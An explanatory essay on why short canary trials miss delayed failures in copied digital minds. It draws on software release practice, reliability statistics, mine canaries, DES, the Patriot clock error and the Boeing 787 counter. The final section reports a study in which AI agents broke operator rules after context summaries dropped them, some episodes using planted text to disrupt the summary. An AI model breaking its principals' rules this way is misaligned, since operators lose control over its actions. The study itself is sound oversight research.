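# Delayed failures in copied digital minds: what short canary trials miss and what faster-running test copies can show

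## Copied minds, canary copies and the length of a trial

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer. Writers have worked out one version, the brain emulation, in the most detail. It is a computer model with the same connections as a scanned human brain. The economist Robin Hanson (2016) calls these emulations "ems" in *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of such minds. An em mimics the signals of one particular brain closely enough to have that person's mental habits and style. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky prefers "digital people", a term that also covers minds descended from humanity but unlike us in many ways. AI models not derived from a brain can also be copied, since an operator can start any number of instances from one stored file.

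Copies of one mind that does a job well could fill a billion posts, but they would all share any hidden fault. An obvious precaution is to start a few copies first and watch them. These are canary copies, named after the birds that miners once carried underground. A few weeks of watching would not reveal a fault that takes forty years of experience to appear. But a computer can run a mind faster than a brain does, so the operator might let the canary copies live through those forty years before the other copies do. Nobody has emulated a human brain, so this accelerated canary is a proposal without direct experiments. The relevant evidence comes from software operations, engineering, medicine and present AI agents, and applying it to copied minds is an inference.

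### Templates and copies

The template is the saved mind from which an operator starts copies. In Hanson's account, loading an existing em into blank hardware produces a second em with exactly the same memories and habits. Their experiences diverge from then on. An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times.

A saved state is a stored snapshot of a mind at a given age, from which an operator can restart the mind or branch off new copies. A template is the saved state that someone has picked for wide release. Hanson estimates that emulated minds could afford to store a snapshot at least every five minutes of subjective time, which is time as the mind experiences it. Fifty years of experience would then produce more than five million snapshots.

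Minds copied from a single template all share its hidden faults. Suppose that one mind in a hundred has a hidden fault that will ruin it at the age of eighty. Among a billion minds of separate origin, about ten million will be faulty, which is a grave loss but leaves 990 million to cope with it. If the billion are copies of a single template, there is a 99 per cent chance that none is faulty and a one per cent chance that all are lost. The average loss is ten million in both cases.

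Hanson's forecast is closer to the second population than the first. He expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original human. He also assumes that complex brains stay poorly understood, so nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond a limited set of tweaks. If so, nobody could find a slow fault by inspecting the template either, and they would have to run the mind to the age of eighty to learn what it becomes by then.

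However, copies diverge as they meet different people and do different work. They all inherit any fault in the template, but their circumstances determine when, and sometimes whether, it shows. A canary copy that breaks down is good evidence about the others because they all started as the same mind, but a canary that stays well shows only that the mind can withstand what that copy experienced.

### What speed costs

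A mind's speed factor is the subjective time it lives per unit of calendar time, which is the time measured by clocks in the outside world. A copy at speed factor 100 lives a century in one calendar year. Hanson names speeds with metric prefixes, so a kilo-em runs at a thousand times human speed and a milli-em at one-thousandth.

Hanson argues that speeding up a trial would not be ruinously expensive, because the cost of running an em should be roughly proportional to its speed, probably for a factor of at least a million above and below the human rate. A brain consists of very many slow parts working at once, so a computer can imitate it with a few processors that each take turns simulating many neurons, or with many processors that each simulate a few. The larger machine costs more and is faster in about the same proportion. In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Grace (2015) compares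 two imaginary ems, Anna and Ben. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory. Memory therefore accounts for most of the cost only for extremely slow minds.

The total cost of a trial barely depends on how fast it runs. If *c* is the cost of running a mind for one calendar year at human speed and *s* is the speed factor, a calendar year at speed *s* costs about *c* × *s*. A trial of *T* subjective years takes *T*/*s* calendar years, so its total cost is about *c* × *s* × *T*/*s* = *c* × *T*. Fifty years of experience need about the same amount of computation whether the operator spreads them over fifty calendar years or runs them in eighteen days at speed factor 1,000, because the faster trial uses a thousand times the hardware for a thousandth of the time.

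The upper limit of this proportionality is less certain. *Scales*, the chapter on speed in Hanson's book, addresses the limit with two comparisons between brains and electronics. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, between one million and 300 million times faster. Neurons also take at least about 20 milliseconds to react, and the fastest electronic circuits switch about ten billion times faster. If a program could compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 of those switching cycles, the emulation would run a million times faster than the brain, and fifty subjective years would pass in about 26 minutes.

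Nobody has written that program, and the 10,000 cycles are an illustration, not a measurement. According to the chapter, energy and cooling could lower what Hanson calls the "top cheap" speed, the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed. Parallel programs also lose some efficiency to coordination, and a chip uses more energy per operation when driven at a higher clock rate. A millionfold speedup is best read as an optimistic upper limit, while a speedup of a hundred or a thousand times requires much weaker assumptions.

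The warning time (the calendar time between a failure in the canary and the same failure in the population) also depends on how fast the population runs. Hanson expects typical workers to be kilo-ems, and a canary copy at speed factor 1,000 would gain nothing on them. If the maximum speed factor is a million, a canary could run at most a thousand times as fast as these workers, which limits the warning time.

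Hanson and Karnofsky both come close to proposing an accelerated canary. Hanson notes that ems could learn a lot about their own futures by watching older copies in the same jobs. Karnofsky imagines a digital person who is curious about meditation and makes a copy, possibly a sped-up one, that devotes several years to it. The original takes up meditation only if the copy liked the results. Karnofsky assumes that digital people are conscious and have human rights, and warns that such experiments would allow enormous abuse if nobody protected informed consent. A canary copy would need that protection more than a volunteer meditator, because its task is to fall ill before the others do.

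### Canary releases in software

Software companies already try out new versions of their programs on a small part of their service. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in its guidance on running reliable services, defines canarying as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change and an evaluation that helps decide whether to proceed with the rollout. Engineers compare the part of the service that receives the change, called the canary, with the rest, called the control.

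In the chapter's worked example, a bad release fails 20 per cent of requests. If it goes only to a canary with 5 per cent of the traffic, only 1 per cent of all requests fail. That figure could easily be mistaken for background noise, so engineers have to look separately at the canary's own error rate, which is still 20 per cent.

The observation window is the period for which an operator watches the canary before releasing widely. Google advises making it long enough for the canary to process a representative sample of the whole service's traffic, which takes more than a handful of queries but less time when the processing rate is higher. It also advises fitting the window to the release schedule. A team that releases daily cannot watch each canary for a week without running several at once, which Google strongly advises against because their signals can contaminate one another. A team that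 releases twenty times a day needs a much shorter window still. The pace of releases can therefore set the length of a trial, regardless of how long a fault would take to appear.

Amazon's cloud division published its waiting times in an article by the engineer Clare Liguori, which AWS (2021) submitted to the US standards agency NIST. AWS calls the wait "bake time" and uses it to catch what Liguori describes as slow-burning problems, which do not appear during the deployment itself. A typical release first goes to a single machine or a small share of the traffic, and AWS then waits at least one hour. It waits at least 12 hours after the first geographical region has the new code, but the minimum falls to between two and four hours after each later group of regions because AWS is more confident in the release by then. The release reaches every region in four or five business days.

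Other figures are similar. Microsoft's *Recommendations for safe deployment practices* advises measuring bake times in hours and days rather than minutes, and its *Validate service updates to avoid disruption to your production API Management instances* tells customers of that service to expect at least 24 hours between phases. The volume of deployments creates pressure not to go slower. AWS says Amazon makes over 150 million deployments a year, or nearly five every second.

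Windows of this length suit programs whose faults mostly appear within hours. Five calendar days would give a canary copy five days of experience at human speed and almost fourteen years at speed factor 1,000. Google also has a rule, written for slow jobs such as video encoding, that a canary should last at least as long as one unit of work. If the unit of work is a forty-year career, the rule would require forty subjective years, though Google did not intend it for this use.

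### The first canaries

The term "canary" comes from the use of birds to detect carbon monoxide in coal mines. In his 1922 textbook *Respiration*, the physiologist J. S. Haldane recalls an inquiry into colliery explosions which found that this gas had killed about 95 per cent of the men who died underground. Miners' lamps do not reveal the gas, so Haldane introduced the plan of carrying a mouse or small bird, for which he cites an 1895 paper. *Progress in State Medicine*, an early medical review, reports that explorers used the mouse test after the Snaefell mining disaster, which killed nineteen of a party of thirty men. According to Nautilus, English mine workers took canaries into a mine after an explosion in 1906, and a British law a few years later required two small caged birds.

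The animals were useful because small warm-blooded creatures breathe and circulate their blood very rapidly, so they take up the gas sooner than men do. By Haldane's figures, a dangerous concentration that takes nearly an hour to affect a man at rest affects a bird or mouse within about five minutes, roughly twelve times as fast. Haldane adds that in the long run small animals are possibly rather less sensitive to the gas than men are. The first canaries were therefore already an accelerated test, and they did not need to be more sensitive than men to be useful.

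The Colliery Guardian (1913) printed results from later trials by the US Bureau of Mines. In air with 0.16 per cent carbon monoxide, a bird showed distress after three minutes and fell from its perch after eighteen, while a mouse was only slightly weak after an hour. Haldane's single figure for birds and mice therefore seems to overstate the mouse's sensitivity. At 0.25 per cent, canaries collapsed in three minutes and mice in twelve. The Colliery Guardian reports that a man left that air after twenty minutes with little discomfort but became very sick an hour later. Someone who watched only the man, and only for those twenty minutes, would have judged the air tolerable.

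Yant, Patty and colleagues (1930), in *The Response of Japanese Waltzing Mice and Canaries to Carbon Monoxide*, cautioned that a man is absorbing gas while the bird sickens, so the margin is not very wide. They also knew of occasional canaries so tolerant of the gas that a man could be seriously poisoned first. A fast copy of a mind would avoid part of this problem because it starts as the same mind as those it protects, whereas a canary and a miner are different animals. But the canary breathed the same air as the miners at the same time, while a fast copy runs at a different speed from the world around the slower copies.

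### Three clocks

Whether a faster copy reaches a fault sooner depends on what triggers the fault. Some faults depend on calendar time. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* explains its bake times partly by the fact that office workers come online in the morning and gamers in the evening, and a release should be exposed to both before it spreads. Google notes that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary deployed at a quiet hour will probably miss them. Running a copy faster does not make these conditions arrive sooner. A mind at speed factor 1,000 would live through more than two and a half years in one calendar day but would still receive only one evening's traffic from outside.

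Other faults depend on subjective time. Hanson expects emulated minds to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries. If he is right and experience alone is the cause, a copy running at speed factor 1,000 would become inflexible within a few calendar months.

A fault may also depend on exposure, the number of events of a given kind that a mind has met. AWS includes exposure in its bake times: besides a number of hours, a team can require at least 100 requests to a particular function before the release moves on, which might take seconds in a busy region or all night in a quiet one. A copied mind might have a fault that shows after ten thousand conversations with angry customers. A copy that handles forty a day would reach that number in 250 working days, while a copy that catalogues archives may never reach it. Speeding up the first copy helps only if the customers speed up too. With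 human callers, a copy running at speed factor 1,000 would spend most of its subjective life waiting for the next call.

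## Why a clean trial says little about later failure

Suppose an operator starts a thousand canary copies, watches them for three months at human speed and sees no failure. How reassuring this is depends on how the risk of failure changes as a mind ages. Engineers measure this risk by the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next short interval given no failure so far. At a hazard rate of 0.01 a year, a copy that is healthy today has about a one per cent chance of failing within a year. The clean trial is useful evidence if the rate is the same at every age, but it is almost useless if the rate starts near zero and climbs. A record without failures cannot show which is the case.

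### If the danger is the same at every age

Let *h* be a constant hazard rate per year. One copy survives *T* years with probability exp(−*hT*). If *n* copies fail independently of one another, they all survive with probability exp(−*nhT*), so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − exp(−*nhT*).

In this formula, the number of copies and the length of the trial matter only through their product, *nT*, measured in copy-years. A thousand copies watched for three months supply 250 copy-years, and so do ten copies watched for 25 years. Both trials have the same chance of showing a failure, so an operator can shorten the trial by using more copies.

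A clean trial puts an upper limit on *h* but does not prove that it is zero. If *h* were 0.012 a year or higher, 250 copy-years would pass without a failure with probability at most exp(−3), or about 5 per cent. The operator can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that *h* is below 3/250. This is the rule of three, where three approximates the natural logarithm of 20. For 99 per cent confidence, the three becomes 4.6. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons: after *n* operations without a certain complication, its risk could still be as high as 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30.

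At the limit of 0.012 a year, 38 per cent of copies would fail within forty years, and a population of a billion would lose about 12 million in its first year. The true rate may be far lower. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is.

For a middling estimate instead of a worst case, suppose we start by treating every value of *h* as equally likely. After 250 clean copy-years, there is then an even chance that the next 250 will also be clean. A billion copies live through those next 250 copy-years in about eight seconds.

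### What aircraft software requires

The same calculation applies to aircraft controls, which have much stricter reliability targets. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, assume that each input to a program has a fixed chance *p* of causing a failure. If *K* inputs arrive per hour, the formula is the one above with *Kp* in place of *h*. They then consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives an average time to failure of about ten billion hours. A tester with one specimen would wait 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure, and a tester with 10,000 specimens would still wait 114 years. Even then, a single failure would give a very poor estimate, and Butler and Finelli note that testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more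 than ten specimens.

Repairing each fault as it turns up does not solve the problem. In one set of NASA test data, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and calculated that the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft target. Finding just the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years, because each fault causes failures more rarely than the one before.

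Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion about equipment that must fail less than once in a billion hours. They examined testing, repair records, redundant designs and good engineering practice, and found that these often fell short by several orders of magnitude, even in combination. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, consider the message still valid, and requirements had since tightened. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station was required to fail no more than once in ten million demands, while the limit for the EPR, a newer reactor design proposed for Britain, was once in a billion.

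They also report that computers had become fast and cheap enough to simulate very long tests, which matters for canary copies. The main doubt is then whether testers can trust the simulated conditions and the method of telling a right answer from a wrong one. They don't accept the fixed limits that other writers have read into the 1993 paper. The lowest failure rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system and their budget.

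Butler and Finelli also considered faster testing. A flight computer takes in about ten inputs a second, so if each test input needs a tenth of a second, testing goes no faster than flying. But if a system receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second, testers could reach the same target in about 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli call such figures optimistic, since slow systems usually need more computation per input and somebody has to check every answer. A mind that normally runs at human speed, on hardware that could run it a thousand times faster, seems closer to the one-input-a-day system than to a flight computer. This comparison is an inference, and checking the mind's conduct would be hard. At a speed factor of 100, examiners would have three months to judge 25 years of it.

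Copied minds may not need targets as strict as those for aircraft. An operator who wants fewer than one copy in a hundred to fail within forty years needs *h* to be below about 0.00025 a year. By the rule of three, 12,000 copy-years without a failure would support that bound, and 48,000 copies could complete them in three months. That is a small trial for an operator who plans to run a billion copies. It would support the forty-year claim if the hazard rate were constant.

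Butler and Finelli note that testing becomes harder still if the chance of failure changes with time. The tester then has to put the system into a state typical of each age and test it there. For a mind, that means running a copy to each of those ages.

### If the danger grows with age

The usual formula for hazard rates that change with age is the Weibull distribution, named after the Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull. According to IEEE's *Weibull distribution*, he introduced it in 1951, and engineers use it for early failures, random failures and wear-out alike. The share of copies that have failed by age *t* is

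*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−(*t*/*c*)^*k*).

Here *c* is the time scale in years. By age *c*, 63 per cent of copies have failed, whatever the value of *k*. The shape *k* determines how the hazard rate changes with age. At age *t* the rate is (*k*/*c*) × (*t*/*c*)^(*k*−1), which is constant if *k* is 1, falls with age if *k* is below 1, and climbs from zero if *k* is above 1. The rate can climb steeply when a fault needs several things to go wrong. If five independent mishaps must all occur, and the chance of each grows in proportion to time, the chance that all five have occurred grows at first with the fifth power of time.

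If a fault has *c* = 30 years and *k* = 5, about four copies in a hundred billion will have failed by three months, 0.4 per cent by age ten, 12 per cent by age twenty, and more than 98 per cent by age forty. These values of *c* and *k* are illustrative, since nobody knows them for any mind.

The chance that *n* independent copies show a failure within *T* years is now 1 − exp(−*n*(*T*/*c*)^*k*). Because time is raised to the fifth power, doubling the observation window has the same effect as using 32 times as many copies. One copy watched for thirty years has a 63 per cent chance of failing. Three months is 1/120 of thirty years, so the operator would need 120⁵ copies, about 25 billion, to have the same chance of seeing a failure in that time. With a billion copies, the chance of seeing even one failure in three months would be only 4 per cent.

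The chance that any of the thousand canary copies described at the start shows this fault during the trial is one in 25 million. After a clean trial, the rule of three gives a hazard rate below 0.012 a year, but the true rate at age thirty is 0.167 a year, about fourteen times higher. The rule is correct for the average hazard during the first three months of life, but it should not be applied to later ages. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, tells them that when a study finds no adverse events, they should ask how many patients it followed "and for how long".

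How much the clean trial proves therefore depends on *k*. If *k* is 1, a thousand clean copies over three months rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any *c* below 83 years. If *k* is 5, they rule out only values below about ten months. An operator would normally estimate *k* from the ages at which copies fail, but a trial without failures provides no such data.

A faster copy reaches the dangerous ages within the same window. At speed factor 100, a copy lives 25 subjective years in three calendar months. If speed does not itself change how a mind fails, one such copy has a 33 per cent chance of failing, and ten independent copies have a 98 per cent chance of at least one failure. The ten fast copies live 250 subjective years in total, the same as the thousand slow ones, so the two trials need about the same amount of computation. The table compares four ways of using those 250 years in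 a three-month window.

| Canary copies | Speed factor | Subjective years lived by each | Chance of seeing a failure if *h* is always 0.012 | Chance of seeing a failure if *c* = 30 and *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 95% | 1 in 25 million |
| 100 | 10 | 2.5 | 95% | 1 in 2,500 |
| 10 | 100 | 25 | 95% | 98% |
| 5 | 200 | 50 | 95% | over 99.9% |

It is sometimes better to test many copies briefly than a few for a long time. When *k* is below 1, the risk of failure is highest at the start, so many short trials will show more failures than a few long ones.

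The difference also affects how much a clean trial should lower an operator's estimate that a template is faulty. Suppose that one template in a hundred has the fault with *c* = 30 and *k* = 5, and that the other ninety-nine never fail. Before any trial, a given template has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty. After a thousand copies have stayed well for three months at human speed, the chance is still 1 per cent to within one part in twenty million. If one copy stays well for the same three months at speed factor 100, the chance falls to about 0.67 per cent. If ten independent copies do so, it falls to about 0.018 per cent.

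Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, uses similar reasoning for new airliners. If 90 per cent of certified models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the rest have one in a hundred, a passenger on a newly certified model faces a risk of about one in a thousand. Almost all of that risk comes from the 10 per cent chance that the design is bad. Strigini's remedy is a growing record of operation without surprises under strict monitoring. That works for a design that is dangerous from its first flight, but a record of a few months would hardly lower the risk from a fault that takes decades to appear.

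### Thresholds

Some faults may be unable to appear before a certain age. For example, a store of fixed size that fills at a steady rate causes no trouble until it is full. Engineers allow for this by adding a starting age *g* to the Weibull formula. The hazard rate is zero before *g*, and after *g* they replace *t* with *t* − *g*. Reliability Analytics, an online collection of engineering calculators, gives "failure free life" as another name for *g*.

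If *g* is forty subjective years, a shorter trial has no chance of showing the failure, however many copies it runs, and gives no hint that it is coming. Running copies faster helps only if they pass the threshold during the trial. In a three-month trial, that takes a speed factor above 160. A canary at speed factor 100 would reach the age of 25 and look healthy. If every copy fails on reaching the threshold, one canary that gets there is enough to reveal the fault.

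A sharp threshold is also the worst case for the population, because copies that start from one template on the same day and run at the same speed would all reach it on the same day. Failures from the Weibull fault are more spread out, with the middle 80 per cent occurring between the ages of 19 and 35.

An operator running a short trial could not tell a true threshold from a steep rise in risk, because a fault that takes 25 billion copies to reveal in three months is, in practice, as undetectable as one that no number of copies could reveal.

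### Copies that live the same life

All the formulas for *n* copies assume independent outcomes. Copies of one mind can violate that assumption more completely than any two people could. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes the kind of program to which the simple formulas apply. Its output depends only on its input, so an input that produces a wrong answer once will produce it every time, and the tester learns nothing by running it again.

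A digital mind depends on its past, but the same reasoning applies to its whole life. If an operator starts a thousand copies from one saved state and gives them all the same experiences and random numbers, they will have the same thoughts and will all fail at the same moment or not at all, so they amount to one observation. Ten identical copies at speed factor 100 would have the same chance of showing the Weibull fault as one copy, 33 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for ten independent copies.

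The calculation can still be valid when all the copies share a template, because the operator wants to know that template's hazard rate. But the copies' lives must be independent of each other after the start. Giving them different work, companions and random numbers helps, but may not help enough. If the fault lies in how the mind forms memories, for instance, it might develop at nearly the same pace in every copy, whatever the copies do. The operator should then count far fewer independent lives than copies.

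Ladkin and Littlewood strictly require that the chance of failure be constant, that the testers notice every failure, and that nothing carry over from one run to the next. Their example is Linux, which leaves part of the computer's memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents as a source of random numbers. In their view, this is enough to rule out the simple formulas at first sight. A mind carries over almost everything it has learned, so the tables that engineers use for software would not apply to it without a model of how it ages.

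Releasing several templates made from different people would limit the shared danger only to the extent that the templates fail independently, and experience with software suggests they may not. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 separately written versions of one program. Different versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

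Testing also can't easily establish that rare failures are independent. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions should fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they really fail together once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing will most likely show no joint failure, and the testers may believe their system is about a thousand times safer than it is. Minds from different people would presumably share fewer faults than copies of one person, but they might still share faults common to human brains or caused by the emulation method.

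### Diethylstilbestrol

With the drug diethylstilbestrol (DES), millions of exposures did not make up for too few years of observation. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Exposure and Cancer*, American doctors prescribed this synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen to pregnant women between 1940 and 1971 to prevent miscarriages and other complications. An estimated 5 to 10 million Americans were exposed, including both mothers and children. About one in 1,000 of the daughters later developed clear cell adenocarcinoma, a cancer of the vagina or cervix, roughly forty times the risk for other women.

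According to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration approved DES for human use in 1941 and for preventing miscarriage in 1947. In 1951 William Dieckmann at the University of Chicago began a randomised trial. Its results, published in 1953, showed that the drug did not prevent miscarriage, but doctors kept prescribing it. The trial could not have revealed a cancer of young adults, because the daughters born during it were toddlers at most when the results came out.

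In 1966 doctors diagnosed a few young women with tumours they had previously seen only in women past the menopause. Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston interviewed the patients' mothers, one of whom wondered whether a drug she had taken while pregnant was the cause. In 1971 they published eight cases, in patients aged 15 to 22. Seven of the eight mothers had taken the drug, DES, while pregnant. A difference that large from the comparison group of mothers would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

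The wait was long because the daughters had to grow up first, and it had little to do with a shortage of subjects. At a risk of one in 1,000, following about 3,000 exposed daughters well into adulthood would have given a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. UChicago Medicine puts the number of American women who took the drug in the 25 years before the discovery at 4.8 million. *Clear cell adenocarcinoma and the current status of DES-exposed females* (1981), based on a registry of over 400 cases, reports that the DES-related cancers occurred between the ages of 7 and 30 and peaked at about 19. A girl born in 1947, when the FDA approved the drug against miscarriage, turned 19 in 1966. If doctors had followed a million exposed daughters only to the age of five, they would probably have found no cases.

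The long latency also meant that more people were exposed to the drug before anyone knew of the danger. The 4.8 million prescriptions over 25 years average about 190,000 women a year, so each further year of delay added roughly that many pregnancies. Once the latency had passed, the large number of exposed people made the danger easier to detect. If only a few thousand women had taken DES, one group of doctors in Boston would have been very unlikely to find eight cases of such a rare cancer.

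The DES daughters were not copies of one another, and most of them never developed the cancer. Copies of one template would be far more alike, so a few canaries might reveal a fault that would only show up among thousands of daughters. But those canaries would still have to reach the age at which the fault appears. Researchers later partly avoided this wait for DES by using rodents, which grow up in weeks or months. The National Cancer Institute reports that a rodent model has been useful in reproducing and predicting the drug's harms. The rodents served as faster canaries, though they are a different species.

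Nobody yet knows when, or whether, the danger to the daughters ends. *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* (White, Weir and colleagues, 2022) cites a registry study that found a second, smaller peak at age 42. In the paper's own data, women born between 1947 and 1971 had 112 cases at ages 60 to 64, compared with about 62 expected from the rates of earlier generations. The estimate is very uncertain, and the data included when the women were born but not whether their mothers had taken the drug. If the excess is real, a study that followed the daughters only to age 30 would have captured the first peak but missed decades of later risk.

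## Failures that build up in running software and AI agents

Engineers can often trace a delayed software failure from the first small error to the moment the system stops. Many programs slow down and fail more often the longer they run, even though their code does not change. Engineers call this software aging. *Accelerated Life Testing (ALT) Applied to Software Systems* (Trivedi, 2021) attributes it to a deterioration of the program's internal state, as errors accumulate in the data it stores.

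### How a running program ages

A memory leak is a simple example. The program reserves memory to handle each request and fails to release all of it. Each request leaks very little, but after enough of them free memory runs short, and the program slows down and eventually crashes. Storage can also fragment, leaving plenty of free space but only in pieces too small to use. Other programs fail to release locks, which reserve a shared resource, until everything else is stuck waiting. Rounding errors can grow with running time, and counters can reach their maximum value.

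One version of the Apache web server leaks memory when it serves pages generated on request. Trivedi measured its life in requests instead of hours, which makes it a case of exposure. At the normal page size, a server process grew past the test's limit of 100 megabytes after about 34,000 requests on average. With larger pages, the processes reached the limit at very similar ages, with a Weibull shape *k* between 22 and 25. The earlier example of a mind that fails with age assumed a *k* of 5. With *k* = 22, the chance that a process has failed by half its time scale *c* is about one in four million.

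Whether a fault looks abrupt or gradual depends partly on what the observer measures. Someone who watched only for failures would see a server run normally for most of its life and then suddenly collapse, even though the growing problem would have been visible in its memory use.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to the battery's clock, which had been running for over 100 hours.

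The computer counted the time since start-up in tenths of a second, a whole number that it could store exactly. To predict a missile's path, it had to convert this count into seconds by multiplying it by one tenth. One tenth has no finite form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer kept only 24 bits of it. According to *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, this made the stored value wrong by about 0.000000095. The error in the converted time was that figure multiplied by the count, so it grew from 0.0034 seconds after one hour (36,000 tenths) to 0.34 seconds after a hundred hours (3.6 million tenths).

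A third of a second matters when the target flies at five times the speed of sound. After the radar detects a likely Scud, the system calculates a "range gate", the area where the missile should appear next, and ignores everything outside it. An error in the time moves the gate away from the missile. GAO calculated the effect for different running times:

| Hours since start-up | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
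|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that the system cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent, which happens after about 20 hours. At Dhahran the shift was five times as large.

Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, adds that an earlier improvement to the software had made the error matter more. The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, so the same error in both times would cancel. Programmers had written a more accurate conversion but did not insert it everywhere it was needed. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the error did not cancel. Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might not have saved the barracks.

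A one-hour trial would have missed this fault no matter how many batteries took part, because a shift of 7 metres leaves the target well inside the gate. But a single measurement of the shift would have been enough to predict the failure. At 7 metres an hour, the gate moves 137 metres in just under 20 hours. This prediction works because the error grows at a constant rate and engineers knew what to measure and how much error the system could tolerate. The examiners of a copied mind might not know how its errors grow, what to measure, or how much error the mind can tolerate.

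The Army had a warning 14 days before the attack. On 11 February it received Israeli data that showed a 20 per cent shift after a Patriot had run for eight hours. The Israelis had collected the data with recorders, which American commanders chose not to attach to their own Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The designers had expected a Patriot to operate for only a few hours at one site, and Army officials assumed that other users did not run theirs for eight hours or more at a time. The officials did not work out when the system would fail. They released corrected software on 16 February, and five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Rebooting the system would have reset the clock to zero and taken 60 to 90 seconds.

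### The Boeing 787's full counter

In 2015 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power on their Boeing 787s at least once every 120 days (Federal Register, 2015). Each of the aircraft's generator control units contains a software counter that overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. If the four main units started at the same time, they would all enter this mode together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in mid-flight.

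The FAA does not give the size of the counter, but the figure fits a common type with a maximum of 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If such a counter adds one every hundredth of a second, it reaches that maximum after about 248.55 days.

Having four generators protects an aircraft against faults that affect one generator at a time, but not when the same counter overflows in all four control units at once. Likewise, running several copies of a digital mind would not protect against a failure triggered by a threshold they all share.

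Boeing found the overflow in laboratory testing. Nothing in the FAA's order suggests that a unit performs worse on day 247 than on day one. Testers who ran a thousand units for 247 days would have about 676 unit-years without a failure. By the rule of three, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one unit in 200 fails per year, but all thousand units would fail within the next two days.

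An engineer who could read the counter could calculate the date of the failure after one day, when the counter has used 0.4 per cent of its range. Here too, a gradual internal change causes a sudden change in the system's behaviour.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the order three and a half years later. It gave airlines 12 months to install corrected software and required them to keep switching the power off until they did.

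### What ages in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in repeated steps, using tools such as email or a web browser and reading the results. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes three properties that researchers often confuse: the number of steps a task requires, the amount of text a model can take in at once (its context window), and whether the system keeps information from one step or session to the next.

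The closest thing an agent has to subjective time is the number of steps it has taken or tokens (words or parts of words) it has processed. By this measure, an agent ages only while it is working, so a busy one can age a great deal in an hour.

As with ordinary software, running an agent does not normally change the underlying model. It changes only the history of the run, so an operator can restore the original agent by deleting that history. In a brain emulation, by contrast, experience would change the mind itself. Present agents therefore offer evidence about faults that build up in a record of past events, but applying that evidence to faults that build up through learning requires a larger inference.

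### Rules that disappear from a summary

When an agent's history grows too long, the surrounding software replaces the older parts with a summary. Engineers call this compaction, and some trigger it after as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow their rules after compaction. In each test, the agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, did a long stretch of harmless work, and was then asked to do something the rule forbade, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked whether its action broke the rule.

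Chen ran 1,323 episodes with seven models under seven conditions, or 189 per condition. No model broke a rule that was still in view, but after a single summary of the history, the models broke the rule in 30 per cent of episodes. By the rule of three, 189 episodes without a violation put the violation rate below 1.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That limit is sound for unsummarised histories, but the rate after one summary was about nineteen times higher, and a trial that ended before the first summary would have missed these failures.

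It is fairly clear that the agents broke the rule because the summary had dropped it. They never broke it when the summary kept it, and broke it 38 per cent of the time when the summary left it out. Those figures include episodes in which Chen had planted text to disrupt the summary, but a smaller check on 81 compaction episodes gave nearly the same result, 0 and 40 per cent. Chen also edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rule in 60 per cent of episodes when the summary lacked it, and in none when Chen put it back. It also never broke the rule when given a full, unsummarised history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone was not the cause, at least up to that length.

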